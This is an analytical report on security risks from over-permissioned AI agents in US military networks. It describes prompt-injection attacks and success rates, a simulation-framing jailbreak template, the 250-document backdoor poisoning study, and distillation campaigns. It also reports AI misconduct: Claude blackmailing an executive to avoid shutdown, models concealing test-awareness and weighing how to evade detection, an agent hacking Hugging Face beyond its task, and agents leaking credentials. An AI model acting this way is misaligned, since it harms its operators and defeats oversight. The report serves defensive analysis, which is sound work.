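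Developers now automate attacks that adapt to the target's responses. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a method in which one model proposes injections and revises them using a score based on those responses. Google argues that weak attacks reveal little about how vulnerable a system is. SecurityWeek reports that another automated method, which discards failed attempts and builds on promising ones, succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 in an email test and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5.

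### How well the newest models resist

Injection success rates had fallen considerably by late 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model withstood 99.79% of indirect injections in the company's own tests, up from 96.23%. OpenAI used the same automated attacker, GPT-Red, to train and test the model, so the result may overstate the model's resistance.

The outside test was harder. Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks from its 2026 competitions against GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. (Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5% in the original competition was the rate for a single attempt, so the match is a coincidence.)

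Anthropic reports even lower rates. On Gray Swan's benchmark, also with 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 2.8% against Claude Fable 5, compared with 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder. Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. The two companies may have used different editions of the Gray Swan set, so their results can't safely be compared closely. All these models already have successors. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed Anthropic's newest release the same month.

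Perfect scores on old prompt injection tests deserve some suspicion. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in a test from the product's pilot now succeeds against any of three recent Anthropic models. This is progress against those attacks, but a test that every model passes can no longer show whether one model is safer than another. OpenAI has retired two of its injection tests for this reason. Dziemian and colleagues add that adaptive attacks have broken defences whose reported attack success rate was 0%.

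The lowest of these published rates are for Anthropic's models and may not apply to the military. The Pentagon has been moving its classified work off those models, and staff build most GenAI.mil agents with a Google tool. Google's models have improved too. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks from the competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

Whether an attack success rate of a few percent is acceptable depends on what the agent can reach. It probably is for an agent that drafts after-action reports from uploaded files. It is harder to accept for an agent with unrestricted access to a commander's mailbox, because a state's intelligence service can send many documents and may need only one to work. Anthropic made a similar point about an earlier browser agent, which it tested against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each environment.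 It wrote that a 1% success rate "still represents meaningful risk".

### "Friendly Fire" and the officers' warnings

AI Now, a research institute critical of the AI industry, thinks low rates are irrelevant. Its "Friendly Fire" demonstration, by Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf, involved checking software for security flaws, a job that defence agencies are keen to give to AI. The researchers asked popular agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to examine unvetted open-source code. Instructions hidden in the material got the agents to run the attacker's commands on the user's own machine. According to AI Now, the agents' built-in safety measures did not stop the attack.

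Prompt injection is much more dangerous when the agent can run code than when it can only write a misleading summary. An attacker who can run commands on a machine can usually do anything the account on it can do, including things the agent has no specific tool for. An agent that checks suspicious code also has to read it, including any instructions an attacker has hidden there.

AI Now concludes that developers can't fix the flaw within the model, and advises against any use of agents in national security. It also doubts that human approval helps much, since people who must approve repeated actions under time pressure tend to do so without much scrutiny. The concealed attacks in the Gray Swan competition partly support this doubt, because a user who sees only a normal-looking answer has no reason to investigate.

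The demonstration does not fully support the first part of the conclusion. A single working exploit proves that an attack is possible but does not establish how often such attacks succeed, and developers have sharply reduced the measured success rates by retraining models. But AI Now is right that nobody has offered a guarantee. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The latest success rates for the Gray Swan attacks are far lower than those of 2025, but still above zero.

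Current and former military officers have given similar warnings. Liav Caspi, who served in the Israeli military's cyberwarfare unit, told Defense News that a successful injection is "like having a spy in your ranks". Caspi co-founded a security company that had found such a vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, so he has both first-hand knowledge of the problem and a commercial interest in it. He advises assuming that some injections will succeed and limiting the data that the assistant and its user can reach.

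Unlike officers who would hold AI back, Andre Slonopas of the Virginia Army National Guard wants defensive AI to be cheaper and more widely available, and trusts the Army's own tools. Slonopas described an exercise in which an attacking AI "absolutely defeated" the human defenders, even though they could watch its traffic. These officers are warning about attacks they expect, and none of them describes an injection that has already succeeded against an American military agent.

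### Does cutting a network off from the internet stop the attack?

Defenders of the classified programme can argue that SIPRNet and JWICS are separate from the public internet, so an adversary can't simply email a hidden instruction to an agent on either network or receive stolen files from it.

The first half of that reply is weaker than it sounds, because intelligence agencies deliberately collect what adversaries write. Analysts bring captured documents and intercepted messages from foreign governments and armed groups onto secret networks. An adversary that expects to lose a laptop or have its messages read could plant instructions in them for an American AI agent. Supplier files and open-source code also enter these networks. The guards between networks may miss a hidden instruction written in ordinary prose.

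Separation does make the attack harder to tailor to the agent. Participants in the Gray Swan competition saw the agent's responses and could keep trying. An attacker who plants a paragraph in a document bound for SIPRNet may never learn whether an agent read it, let alone why the attack failed, and so can't adapt. They would also have to guess what tools the agent has.

Most of the models on the classified networks come from companies that also sell to the public, so an adversary can practise on a commercial version until an attack works. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, also worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others. One template, which told the model that it was inside a simulation, needed only small changes to succeed in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker with a template like that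 doesn't need to know much about the target. The military's version may have different safeguards and instructions, though, so success on the commercial version wouldn't guarantee success on the real network.

The second half of the reply is much stronger, because an agent on SIPRNet can't email a stranger, and data moving to a less secret network has to pass a guard and perhaps a human reviewer. Caspi told Defense News that the hijacked agent is an insider, "but it's sitting in one room, and it can't leave the room". Caspi was describing Ask Sage, an AI tool that lets Army users restrict which data a model can reach and keeps that data apart from outside sources.

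Isolating a secret network from the internet offers less protection when an agent has broad rights inside it. Even without an internet connection, a hijacked agent could delete or alter records, or leave a warning out of a summary that a commander relies on. It could also copy files from a restricted folder into one that many more people can open, where a human spy with modest access might find them. Data could conceivably get out too, more slowly, if the agent slipped a sensitive detail into a routine report that staff later cleared for release, though a careful reviewer might well catch it.

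Network separation blocks the simplest way that American agents on classified networks could feed Chinese intelligence, which leaves sabotage and deception as the more likely results of an injection there. Agents on the unclassified network have less of this protection. The secrets on that network are less valuable, but staff have built agents there by the hundred thousand, and email from outside arrives every day.

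## How could poisoned data or a stolen model help an adversary?

Data poisoning means planting false or malicious material in a model's training data, its memory or the documents it retrieves. Unlike prompt injection, which works only if the agent follows hidden text, it can work on an agent that follows only its user's instructions. For example, if a supplier changes a stock figure in the parts database from 40 pumps to 400, the entry contains no instructions at all. The supply-planning agent reads the number correctly but orders too few pumps, and the base runs out.

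An adversary can also copy the model, imitate it or get it to reveal what it has learned. Permissions matter a great deal for some of these attacks but hardly at all for others.

### Where poison can enter

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples to shape its behaviour. Anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of getting text into the pretraining data. Fine-tuning data is harder to reach, but *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers often get it from outside contractors, whom an adversary might infiltrate. Poisoned data from either stage can affect everyone who uses the model until the developer retrains or replaces it.

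The documents an agent fetches while it works are easier for an adversary to tamper with than its training data. A supplier can put a false figure in the parts database, and a foreign ministry can put one in a report it expects American analysts to collect. The effect ends when someone corrects the document, provided nobody has copied the error elsewhere.

Few outsiders can write to an agent's memory directly, but the agent may save false information that they send it. For example, a delivery notice might give a false lead time for a part, which the agent saves for future orders. An officer may delete the notice months later without knowing that the agent saved the figure. The error then remains until somebody inspects the memory, which most office staff have little reason to do.

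The Pentagon can't use an agent's permissions to control what training data a developer scraped from the web years earlier. Permissions matter much more for documents the agent fetches, since an agent that can open only the parts database can pick up false figures only from there. The danger from poisoned memory depends largely on how many other agents share that memory.

### The 250-document study

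In October 2025 Souly and colleagues, a team mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, showed that at least one simple attack can work without the attacker controlling a fixed percentage of a model's training data. Researchers had previously assumed that attackers needed to control such a percentage, which would protect large models because even 0.1% of a vast dataset is a lot of text.

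The team pretrained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). In the main comparison, each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest processed more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and trained every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

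Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains the trigger. In this case, the model would produce gibberish after the phrase but write normally otherwise. Anthropic says the team chose this low-stakes behaviour partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining.

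A hundred poisoned documents didn't reliably backdoor any of the models, but 250 worked at every model size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted a rise of 50 as a clear breakdown, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

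Smaller experiments gave similar results. The team continued pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point, and it learned to switch from English to German at a trigger. They also fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones this attack needed. The Llama backdoor is closer to what an intelligence service would want, because it unlocks behaviour that the developer tried to block. But the attacker would have to get poisoned examples into a curated dataset.

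The figure of 250 documents is not an estimate of what it would take to poison a military agent. Souly and colleagues used only models that were small by 2026 standards, and they did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the safety training that a commercial model goes through. They describe earlier findings on that question as inconclusive. In their own work, further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. They also did not try to make an agent misuse a tool. Copying files whenever a certain phrase appears is more complicated than writing gibberish, so teaching a model to do it may take more poisoned documents or fail altogether.

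Anthropic argues that the finding helps defenders more than attackers, because an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen page into the training data, and someone who can do that could always make the page longer. Defenders can also inspect the data and the finished model after the attacker has committed to a plan. That seems right for a developer, though 420,000 poisoned tokens are easy to miss among 260 billion. It is less reassuring for the Pentagon, which buys finished models and probably can't search their training data.

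### How one false record spreads

If the supply-planning agent can only read the parts database, the false stock figure produces one bad list for one officer. If the agent can also save a summary to a shared folder each morning, a maintenance agent could read it and schedule pump replacements on thirty aircraft. Another agent could then use that schedule to draft a readiness report for the base commander, with every agent working properly. An analyst might have doubted the figure in a supplier's entry, but it would now reach the commander in a report from a trusted account.

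The summary, the schedule and the report also appear to confirm one another, although all three are based on the same entry. Intelligence analysts call this circular reporting when human sources repeat each other. Agents could make it more common by rewriting each other's work faster than anyone can trace a claim to its source.

Correcting the original entry then fixes very little, because the old summary stays in the folder and the maintenance agent may have saved the figure in its memory. If the supply-planning agent consults yesterday's summary before writing today's, it could reintroduce the error. Over-permissioning makes this worse because each extra place an agent can write to gives the false record another way to spread. The scenario is hypothetical, though, and a physical count of the pumps would stop the error from spreading.

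An error like this can do more harm than a leak. If China obtained the true stock list, the Americans would still have accurate information and could change their plans once they discovered the leak. With a false list, commanders may send aircraft assuming that spares exist. The adversary would know they were mistaken, which could be valuable in a crisis. When commanders discover the error, they also have to wonder what else the agents got wrong.

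Some leaks, however, do more harm than any false stock figure. If a document names a human source inside a foreign government, leaking it may get that person killed. False data helps an adversary only if it looks plausible and influences an important decision, and the adversary may never find out whether it did. Leaks are therefore more dependable for most spies. False data becomes more attractive just before a conflict, when commanders have little time to check it.

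### Copying the weights

A model's weights, the numbers that make it up, are stored in files. Whoever copies the files can run the model on their own computers, retrain it to remove its safeguards and use it without a developer watching. An adversary planning to attack American military agents could also practise on the copy. Adversaries can already practise on the commercial version, but its developer can notice and close the account.

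*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research institute RAND, sets out five levels of protection against this kind of theft. A company at level 3 should be able to stop cybercrime syndicates and many insiders. Level 5 is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

The leading American developers are still far from level 5. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) gives the rating as below level 3. The difference hardly matters here, because even a company at level 3 could not count on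 stopping skilled hackers who work for a government.

Recent break-ins make the low rating believable. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which also puts the leading companies at roughly level 3, describes how an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through a contractor's access. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) recounts how the security start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts. Someone who can use a model does not necessarily have its weights, and an employee's account may not give access to either. But a state's hackers could start in the same way, with more time and money to continue.

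Harjas argues that it makes no sense for American companies to race ahead until they can stop states from stealing their models, because a theft would erase their lead at once. Critics of over-permissioned agents make a similar argument about the Pentagon. The argument is serious, but a thief would still need enough chips to run the model widely. The theft would also matter less if Chinese developers were already close behind.

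Most of the risk from poisoned data or a stolen model is unrelated to how military staff set up their agents. A thief would probably try the developer first, since a company that can't reliably stop state hackers is easier to break into than a classified network.

Permissions matter if an agent can reach a model store, where an organisation keeps its weights, or a training pipeline, the software that feeds data into training. For example, an engineering agent that installs new models on a military platform has to read the weights and replace old ones. An adversary who hijacked it could try to install tampered weights, and every agent on the platform might then run on them. Stealing the files would be harder, because a large model's weights take up a lot of space and a classified network has no direct route out. For this agent, permission to change a model is therefore more dangerous than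 permission to read one. Few agents need either permission, but one that runs under an administrator's login could have both by accident.

### Distillation through ordinary queries

An adversary can also copy much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights, by training a weaker "student" model on the stronger model's answers. This is called distillation, and companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute with China is over covert distillation of someone else's models.

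Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

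Anthropic made a larger accusation in June. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* describes a letter in which the company attributed 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts, over about six weeks, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. According to the national security site Lawfare, Anthropic also argued in the letter that such campaigns would help the Chinese military and let Chinese companies match Mythos Preview's hacking abilities sooner.

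The figures in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, are larger again.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges attributed by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

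The periods differ too much to use the table as a ranking, and Alibaba's total overlaps with the one in the June letter. Anthropic also accuses SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of setting up its own reseller through a shell company.

The companies particularly wanted Claude's reasoning, the step-by-step working behind an answer, because it can teach a student model more than the answer alone. Anthropic now hides most of that reasoning behind a summary. According to the September account, one company sent over 12,000 test requests, each trying a different technique to get the full reasoning, and then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

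Some of the companies exposed their own side's secrets in the process. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own models'. One Moonshot customer, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, submitted surveillance data on one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. DeepSeek forwarded material containing working credentials for a Russian government database. An American company received sensitive Chinese and Russian security data because the users didn't know where their AI service was sending it. American critics fear a similar accident in the other direction, and this one happened without any prompt injection.

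### How strong is the evidence, and does it concern permissions?

The US government backed the accusations on 8 September. The NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They wrote that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They also advised American developers to "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers, which amounts to mildly poisoning the data used to train the distillers' models.

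China's government rejects the accusations. In July, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) said that they lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. After the advisory, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) repeated both points and called distillation a normal and neutral technique. The ministry has a point about the technique, but Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to use, whereas Anthropic bars Chinese companies from using Claude. The ministry criticised such restrictions as unfair but did not address the alleged fake accounts.

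The six companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the advisory, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June either.

In July, American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build its new Kimi K3. Independent researchers were sceptical, citing a lack of evidence, and some highlighted K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The September publications give much more detail, but outsiders still can't inspect the account records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

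The advisory also contains at least one apparent error. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although both came out after that period. The agencies also say that Moonshot's K3 drew on significant data from Claude Fable 5, while Anthropic describes a Moonshot campaign aimed mainly at its Opus models. These problems weaken the claims about particular models more than the general claim that large-scale distillation occurred, for which Anthropic gives dates, volumes and methods.

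Even if every accusation is true, distillation is weak evidence against over-permissioned military agents. It would show that Chinese companies are working hard to acquire American AI, but they need only a customer's access to distill a model. Alibaba could have sent the same questions to Claude even if every Pentagon agent had only the permissions it needed. A model that exists only on military networks would be an exception, since an adversary would have to reach it through someone's account or agent. Even then, a campaign as large as Alibaba's, which peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, would be hard to hide.

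### Models that have learned secrets

Some models may soon contain classified information. According to beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, *MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. Models on classified networks could already use secret documents to answer questions, but they were not trained on them. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, give access only to company staff with clearances, and test the idea on unclassified data first. The May 2026 agreements let commercial AI operate on classified networks, which is separate from training it there.

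Training adjusts a model's weights so that it predicts the training text better. The model may memorise some passages almost word for word, especially if they recur, and can learn many more facts that it could restate in other words. Anyone who obtained the weights of a model trained on battlefield assessments could question the model about those assessments for as long as they liked. The weights would therefore need the same protection as the most sensitive document in the training data.

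Such a model would also undermine the need-to-know principle. When an agent fetches a secret report, ordinary software can check whether the user may open it. That check no longer works once a model has learned the report, because the information is mixed into the same numbers that produce every other answer. A logistics officer and a submarine analyst using the same model would both get answers from a system that contains the report. The developer can train the model to refuse the officer's questions about submarines, but that is only a learned tendency, like ignoring hidden instructions, and a persistent user might get around it.

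This makes the model itself a kind of over-permissioned system, even if its account can't open any files. Training a separate model for each compartment would restore some of the boundaries, but it would cost more and lose the connections between compartments, which are presumably one reason to train on classified data.

Experts cited in *Pentagon's plan to feed classified secrets into AI models* (2026) think the data can be kept off the public internet and that misuse inside the Pentagon is the harder problem. A spy with a modest clearance and an ordinary account wouldn't need to steal the model's weights if prompts could get it to reveal secrets the spy isn't cleared to see.

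It is unclear how much a spy would learn from a stolen model. Models lose or blur much of their training data, and they also produce convincing false details, so the spy might not be able to tell a real ship movement from a fictional one. The original document would be more useful. But even a vague answer could confirm something an adversary already suspected.

Training models on intelligence could also give adversaries a new way to poison them, since intelligence agencies collect what adversaries write. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that a small number of documents might be enough to create a simple backdoor, even in a large collection. But the adversary would have to get those documents collected and chosen for training, and would then need a way to get the trigger into the finished model's input.

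### Is 30 days enough to check for tampering?

The January memorandum's target of using new models within 30 days of release allows time for one important check, that nobody altered the weights on their way to the department. A developer can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. The department can compute the fingerprint of the copy it receives and compare the two, which should take hours at most. The check is reliable provided the published fingerprint itself came by a trustworthy route.

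The comparison can't reveal poison that entered during training, because the developer would have fingerprinted the poisoned model. Looking for a backdoor is much harder. Souly and colleagues note that typical evaluations can miss one, since the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger that testers don't know. A month allows a fair number of attempts, but even a year of testing could not prove that a model has no backdoor, so the deadline is only part of the problem.

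The 30-day target reduces the chance that somebody else finds the flaw before the department starts using the model. Outside researchers often discover a model's weaknesses only after its release, and a department that waited six months could learn from their work. But it would spend those months using an older model, which might be easier to fool with prompt injection. Starting the tests before the public release would ease this tradeoff, if developers agreed to it. Narrow permissions would help in either case, because they limit what a backdoored model can do even if nobody finds the backdoor.

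## In what ways is an over-permissioned agent like an insider who leaks secrets?

Like a careless or disloyal employee, an agent can leak information that no outsider has tried to get. Prompt injection, data poisoning and model theft, by contrast, all start with an outsider. The US government's standard definition of insider risk, which Pistillo, Stix and colleagues quote in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), covers insiders who use their authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. An over-permissioned agent has authorised access, and the definition doesn't require bad intentions. But most of the government's insider rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover software.

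Pistillo and colleagues, from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research and the advocacy group AI Policy Network, call the insider risk from AI "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. This is fair for the consequences, since a leaked file does the same damage whoever leaks it, but much less accurate for the causes and remedies.

### Graves's counterintelligence argument

Melissa Graves, who teaches intelligence and security studies at The Citadel, a military college, makes a narrower comparison in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (2026). It covers AI systems that have trusted access, some discretion over how they do their work, and influence over what an institution believes, when the institution can't easily see how they reach their results. Graves thinks such a system is a problem for counterintelligence, the work of protecting an organisation from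 spies. By contrast, a model that only invents an answer has an accuracy problem, and one with a software vulnerability has a cybersecurity problem.

The supply-planning agent with its own narrow account barely meets this test, because it reads one database and writes one list, which the officer can check. With the officer's full login, the same agent chooses which emails and contract files to open, and the officer sees only the result.

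Graves's first two examples are Robert Hanssen and Aldrich Ames. Hanssen worked in FBI counterintelligence and spied for Moscow for more than two decades. The bureau identified him only after it got evidence from a Russian source. Ames, at the CIA, passed polygraph tests while living far beyond his visible means. Access controls did little to stop either man because their jobs required the access. Both also knew how their agencies looked for spies.

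A model could get past checks in a similar way if it behaved better whenever it recognised a test. Some evidence suggests that models can recognise tests without admitting it. Graves describes an Anthropic tool that translates part of a model's internal activity into ordinary language. The translations suggested that two of the company's models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, thought they were being tested more often than they acknowledged in their answers. In another case, Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and the translation suggested that it was considering how to avoid detection. The translation is only partial, so this evidence isn't conclusive. But an agency that judged these models only by their written answers would have missed both signs.

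Kim Philby is the spy who matters most to Graves's argument. He spied for the Soviet Union while running the anti-Soviet section of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, and later handled its liaison with American intelligence in Washington. Besides stealing secrets, he could influence how two governments understood the Soviet Union. American agencies are about to give AI some of this influence. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in April 2026 that within a couple of years AI co-workers would "help draft key judgments" for the agency's analysts. An agent that drafts a judgment has already chosen which reports to include and which to omit.

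Least privilege does little about the Philby problem. Suppose an agent is allowed to read only the forty reports an analyst needs for one assessment. It has no excess permissions, but it can still leave out the two reports that contradict the rest, and the analyst may never look at them. Graves's most serious worry is therefore how far to trust agents, which would remain a concern even if every agent had exactly the access its task required.

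Permissions matter more once an agent is found to have gone wrong. Graves wants agencies to appoint AI counterintelligence officers who would track which agents touched which data and which finished products they shaped. If an agent turned out to be unreliable, the agency would have to reopen the judgments it had influenced, as it would review the cases a mole worked on. This review might take an afternoon if the agent had access to only one database, but if it had been reading the whole agency's files for six months, officials might not even be able to list the affected reports.

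The officers would also recheck models periodically, as the government reinvestigates cleared staff. This is in tension with the January memorandum's target of putting new models into use within 30 days of release. A new model inside an existing agent would probably inherit the old model's permissions, as if a new employee took over a colleague's clearance without a background check.

### Agents have no motive for treason

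People betray their countries for money, ideology or ego, or because someone coerces them. Graves accepts that none of these reasons applies to a model, but a model can still act against its owner's wishes. The best-known evidence of this is a set of tests Anthropic ran in 2025.

In the first test, Anthropic gave Claude control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails showed that Kyle, an executive, was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down that afternoon. Claude wrote to Kyle and threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic then tried similar scenarios on 16 models from several developers. Most showed some tendency to blackmail, and in other scenarios some leaked confidential information.

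The researchers designed these situations to put the models under pressure, and Pistillo and colleagues concede that a model which misbehaves in such a test won't necessarily do so in real use. Later models have also done much better, and in May 2026 Anthropic reported a blackmail rate "near zero" for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company attributes the original result to Claude having learned from decades of fiction about machines that resist being switched off. It found that training a model on the reasons for good behaviour worked far better than training it on examples.

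A near-zero rate would be less reassuring if the model recognised the scenario as a test, which is more likely once the test is famous. Blackmail was never the most plausible danger from a military agent, as Graves also says. An agent is more likely to pursue its assigned goal by means that nobody would have approved. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent undergoing a security test broke into the AI company Hugging Face to look for the test's answers, although nobody had told it to attack the company, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026).

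The lack of a motive makes agents safer in one way, because a foreign intelligence officer can't win them over with cash or flattery. But it also makes several of the usual defences ineffective. Investigators caught Ames partly by looking at his finances, and an agent has no bank account. The threat of decades in prison presumably deters many people with clearances, but it can't deter a program. A foreign service also doesn't need to spend months cultivating an agent if a hidden instruction will work.

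### Copies, inspection and speed

An agent is easier to investigate than a person. Graves points out that institutions can pause a model, copy it, study its training data and probe its weights, none of which they could do with Hanssen. If the supply-planning agent sends a contract file to a stranger, its owners can give a copy of the agent the same request and documents a thousand times and count how often the copy leaks the file. They can then remove one document at a time until the behaviour stops.

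However, most of this requires access that the Pentagon may not have. It buys finished models from commercial developers, so it can easily rerun an agent but may need the developer's help to look inside the model. The developer usually has no access to the secret documents that prompted the behaviour. Graves therefore wants the Pentagon and developers to work together.

Copying is also a weakness. If one logistics officer turns out to be a spy, the others are probably still loyal, but a flaw in an agent's underlying model is shared by every agent built on it. The agents on GenAI.mil share a handful of models. Their permissions and instructions differ, so they wouldn't all fail at once. But human insiders who leak secrets are a few people among millions, and bad agents may not be as rare.

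An agent could also work faster than a human insider. Hanssen passed secrets to Moscow over more than twenty years, which gave the FBI many chances to notice, though it missed them. An agent with broad access could copy a comparable number of files in a morning. Security experts who spoke to Nextgov/FCW about agents as intruders said they differ from human hackers mainly in speed and scale. An agent can also keep trying long after a person would have given up or begun to doubt the job was worth it.

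Most of those experts did not think agents had made existing security methods obsolete, which is a reasonable objection to treating agents as a new kind of spy. Separate accounts, good logs and limits on what each account can reach were sound advice before agents existed. An agency that followed it would contain most leaks without deciding whether its software was trustworthy. The counterintelligence approach adds to these measures mainly for agents that shape analysis, because an agent could write a misleading summary without breaking any access rule.

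### Leaking in the course of an ordinary task

Many human leaks involve no treason either. Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* describes how military enthusiasts have repeatedly posted restricted material on the forums of the video game *War Thunder* to win arguments about weapons.

An agent can leak in a similar way, by giving something away while doing what its user asked. *The Pentagon's A.I. agents could complete mission and still leak secrets* (Oktenli, 2026) warns of this possibility. Suppose the logistics officer asks the supply-planning agent to find out why a part is late. The agent emails the supplier and, to be helpful, explains that the base needs the part before thirty aircraft leave on the 14th. The supplier replies with a delivery date. Any measure of task completion would count this as a success, even though the agent has told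 the supplier how many aircraft are leaving and when.

The same thing happens with coding agents. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an assistant that couldn't find a settings file during a routine code review. It had permission to read all the variables stored on the computer, so it collected those instead and leaked working passwords. A human programmer might well have asked a colleague where the file was.

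These leaks happen without an attacker, so better resistance to prompt injection won't prevent them. Tighter permissions help a great deal. If the supply-planning agent can't send email, it can't tell a supplier about the 14th, and an assistant that can't read passwords can't leak them.

### The Accenture case

The closest reported case in the American military involves a contractor for the consulting firm Accenture. People familiar with the incident told *WIRED* that the contractor connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to a Pentagon system that several intelligence agencies use. The system holds controlled unclassified information and runs on NIPRNet, the military's unclassified network. *Accenture contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the *WIRED* report of 29 October.

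The contractor reportedly gave the agent login credentials so that it could write code and set up cloud servers. These gave it administrator access and let it bypass the normal login controls. The agent ran for two months and needed internet access for its work. While online, it appears to have sent the credentials, passwords and a map of the network to a third-party website. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had flagged that site as high risk because a flaw there could let hackers make a coding agent steal credentials.

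Accenture rejects this account, which rests on anonymous sources. A spokesperson told *WIRED* that the allegations "were thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit", but the company did not say who had investigated, and the investigation isn't public. The Defense Department said it doesn't comment on the status of its networks.

Even if the sources are right, the known harm is limited. *美媒曝五角大楼安全事故* (2026), a longer summary from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that *WIRED* found no evidence that hackers reached secret or top secret systems. One source did not know what happened to the data after it reached the website, or whether the site kept it. Nobody has reported that China or any other foreign government obtained it.

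Experts told *WIRED* that the damage could spread to networks that handle classified data. Developers test some tools and code on NIPRNet before moving them to those networks, so an attacker with the leaked credentials could try to plant a backdoor in the code and wait for someone to transfer it. Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, said the government's automated code checks look for flaws and may not recognise a deliberate backdoor. The report does not say that anyone has planted such a backdoor.

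The case is poor evidence about the Pentagon's own programme, because one contractor reportedly made the connection, no policy called for it, and the department currently bars its staff from using Claude. Supporters of faster adoption could even cite it as a reason to give people good official tools sooner. It is better evidence about people's habits, since the contractor, like the logistics officer, is said to have handed over a powerful login for convenience. Official approval of a platform doesn't remove this temptation. A narrower account could have limited what the agent gave away, but only if the contractor had been willing to use one.

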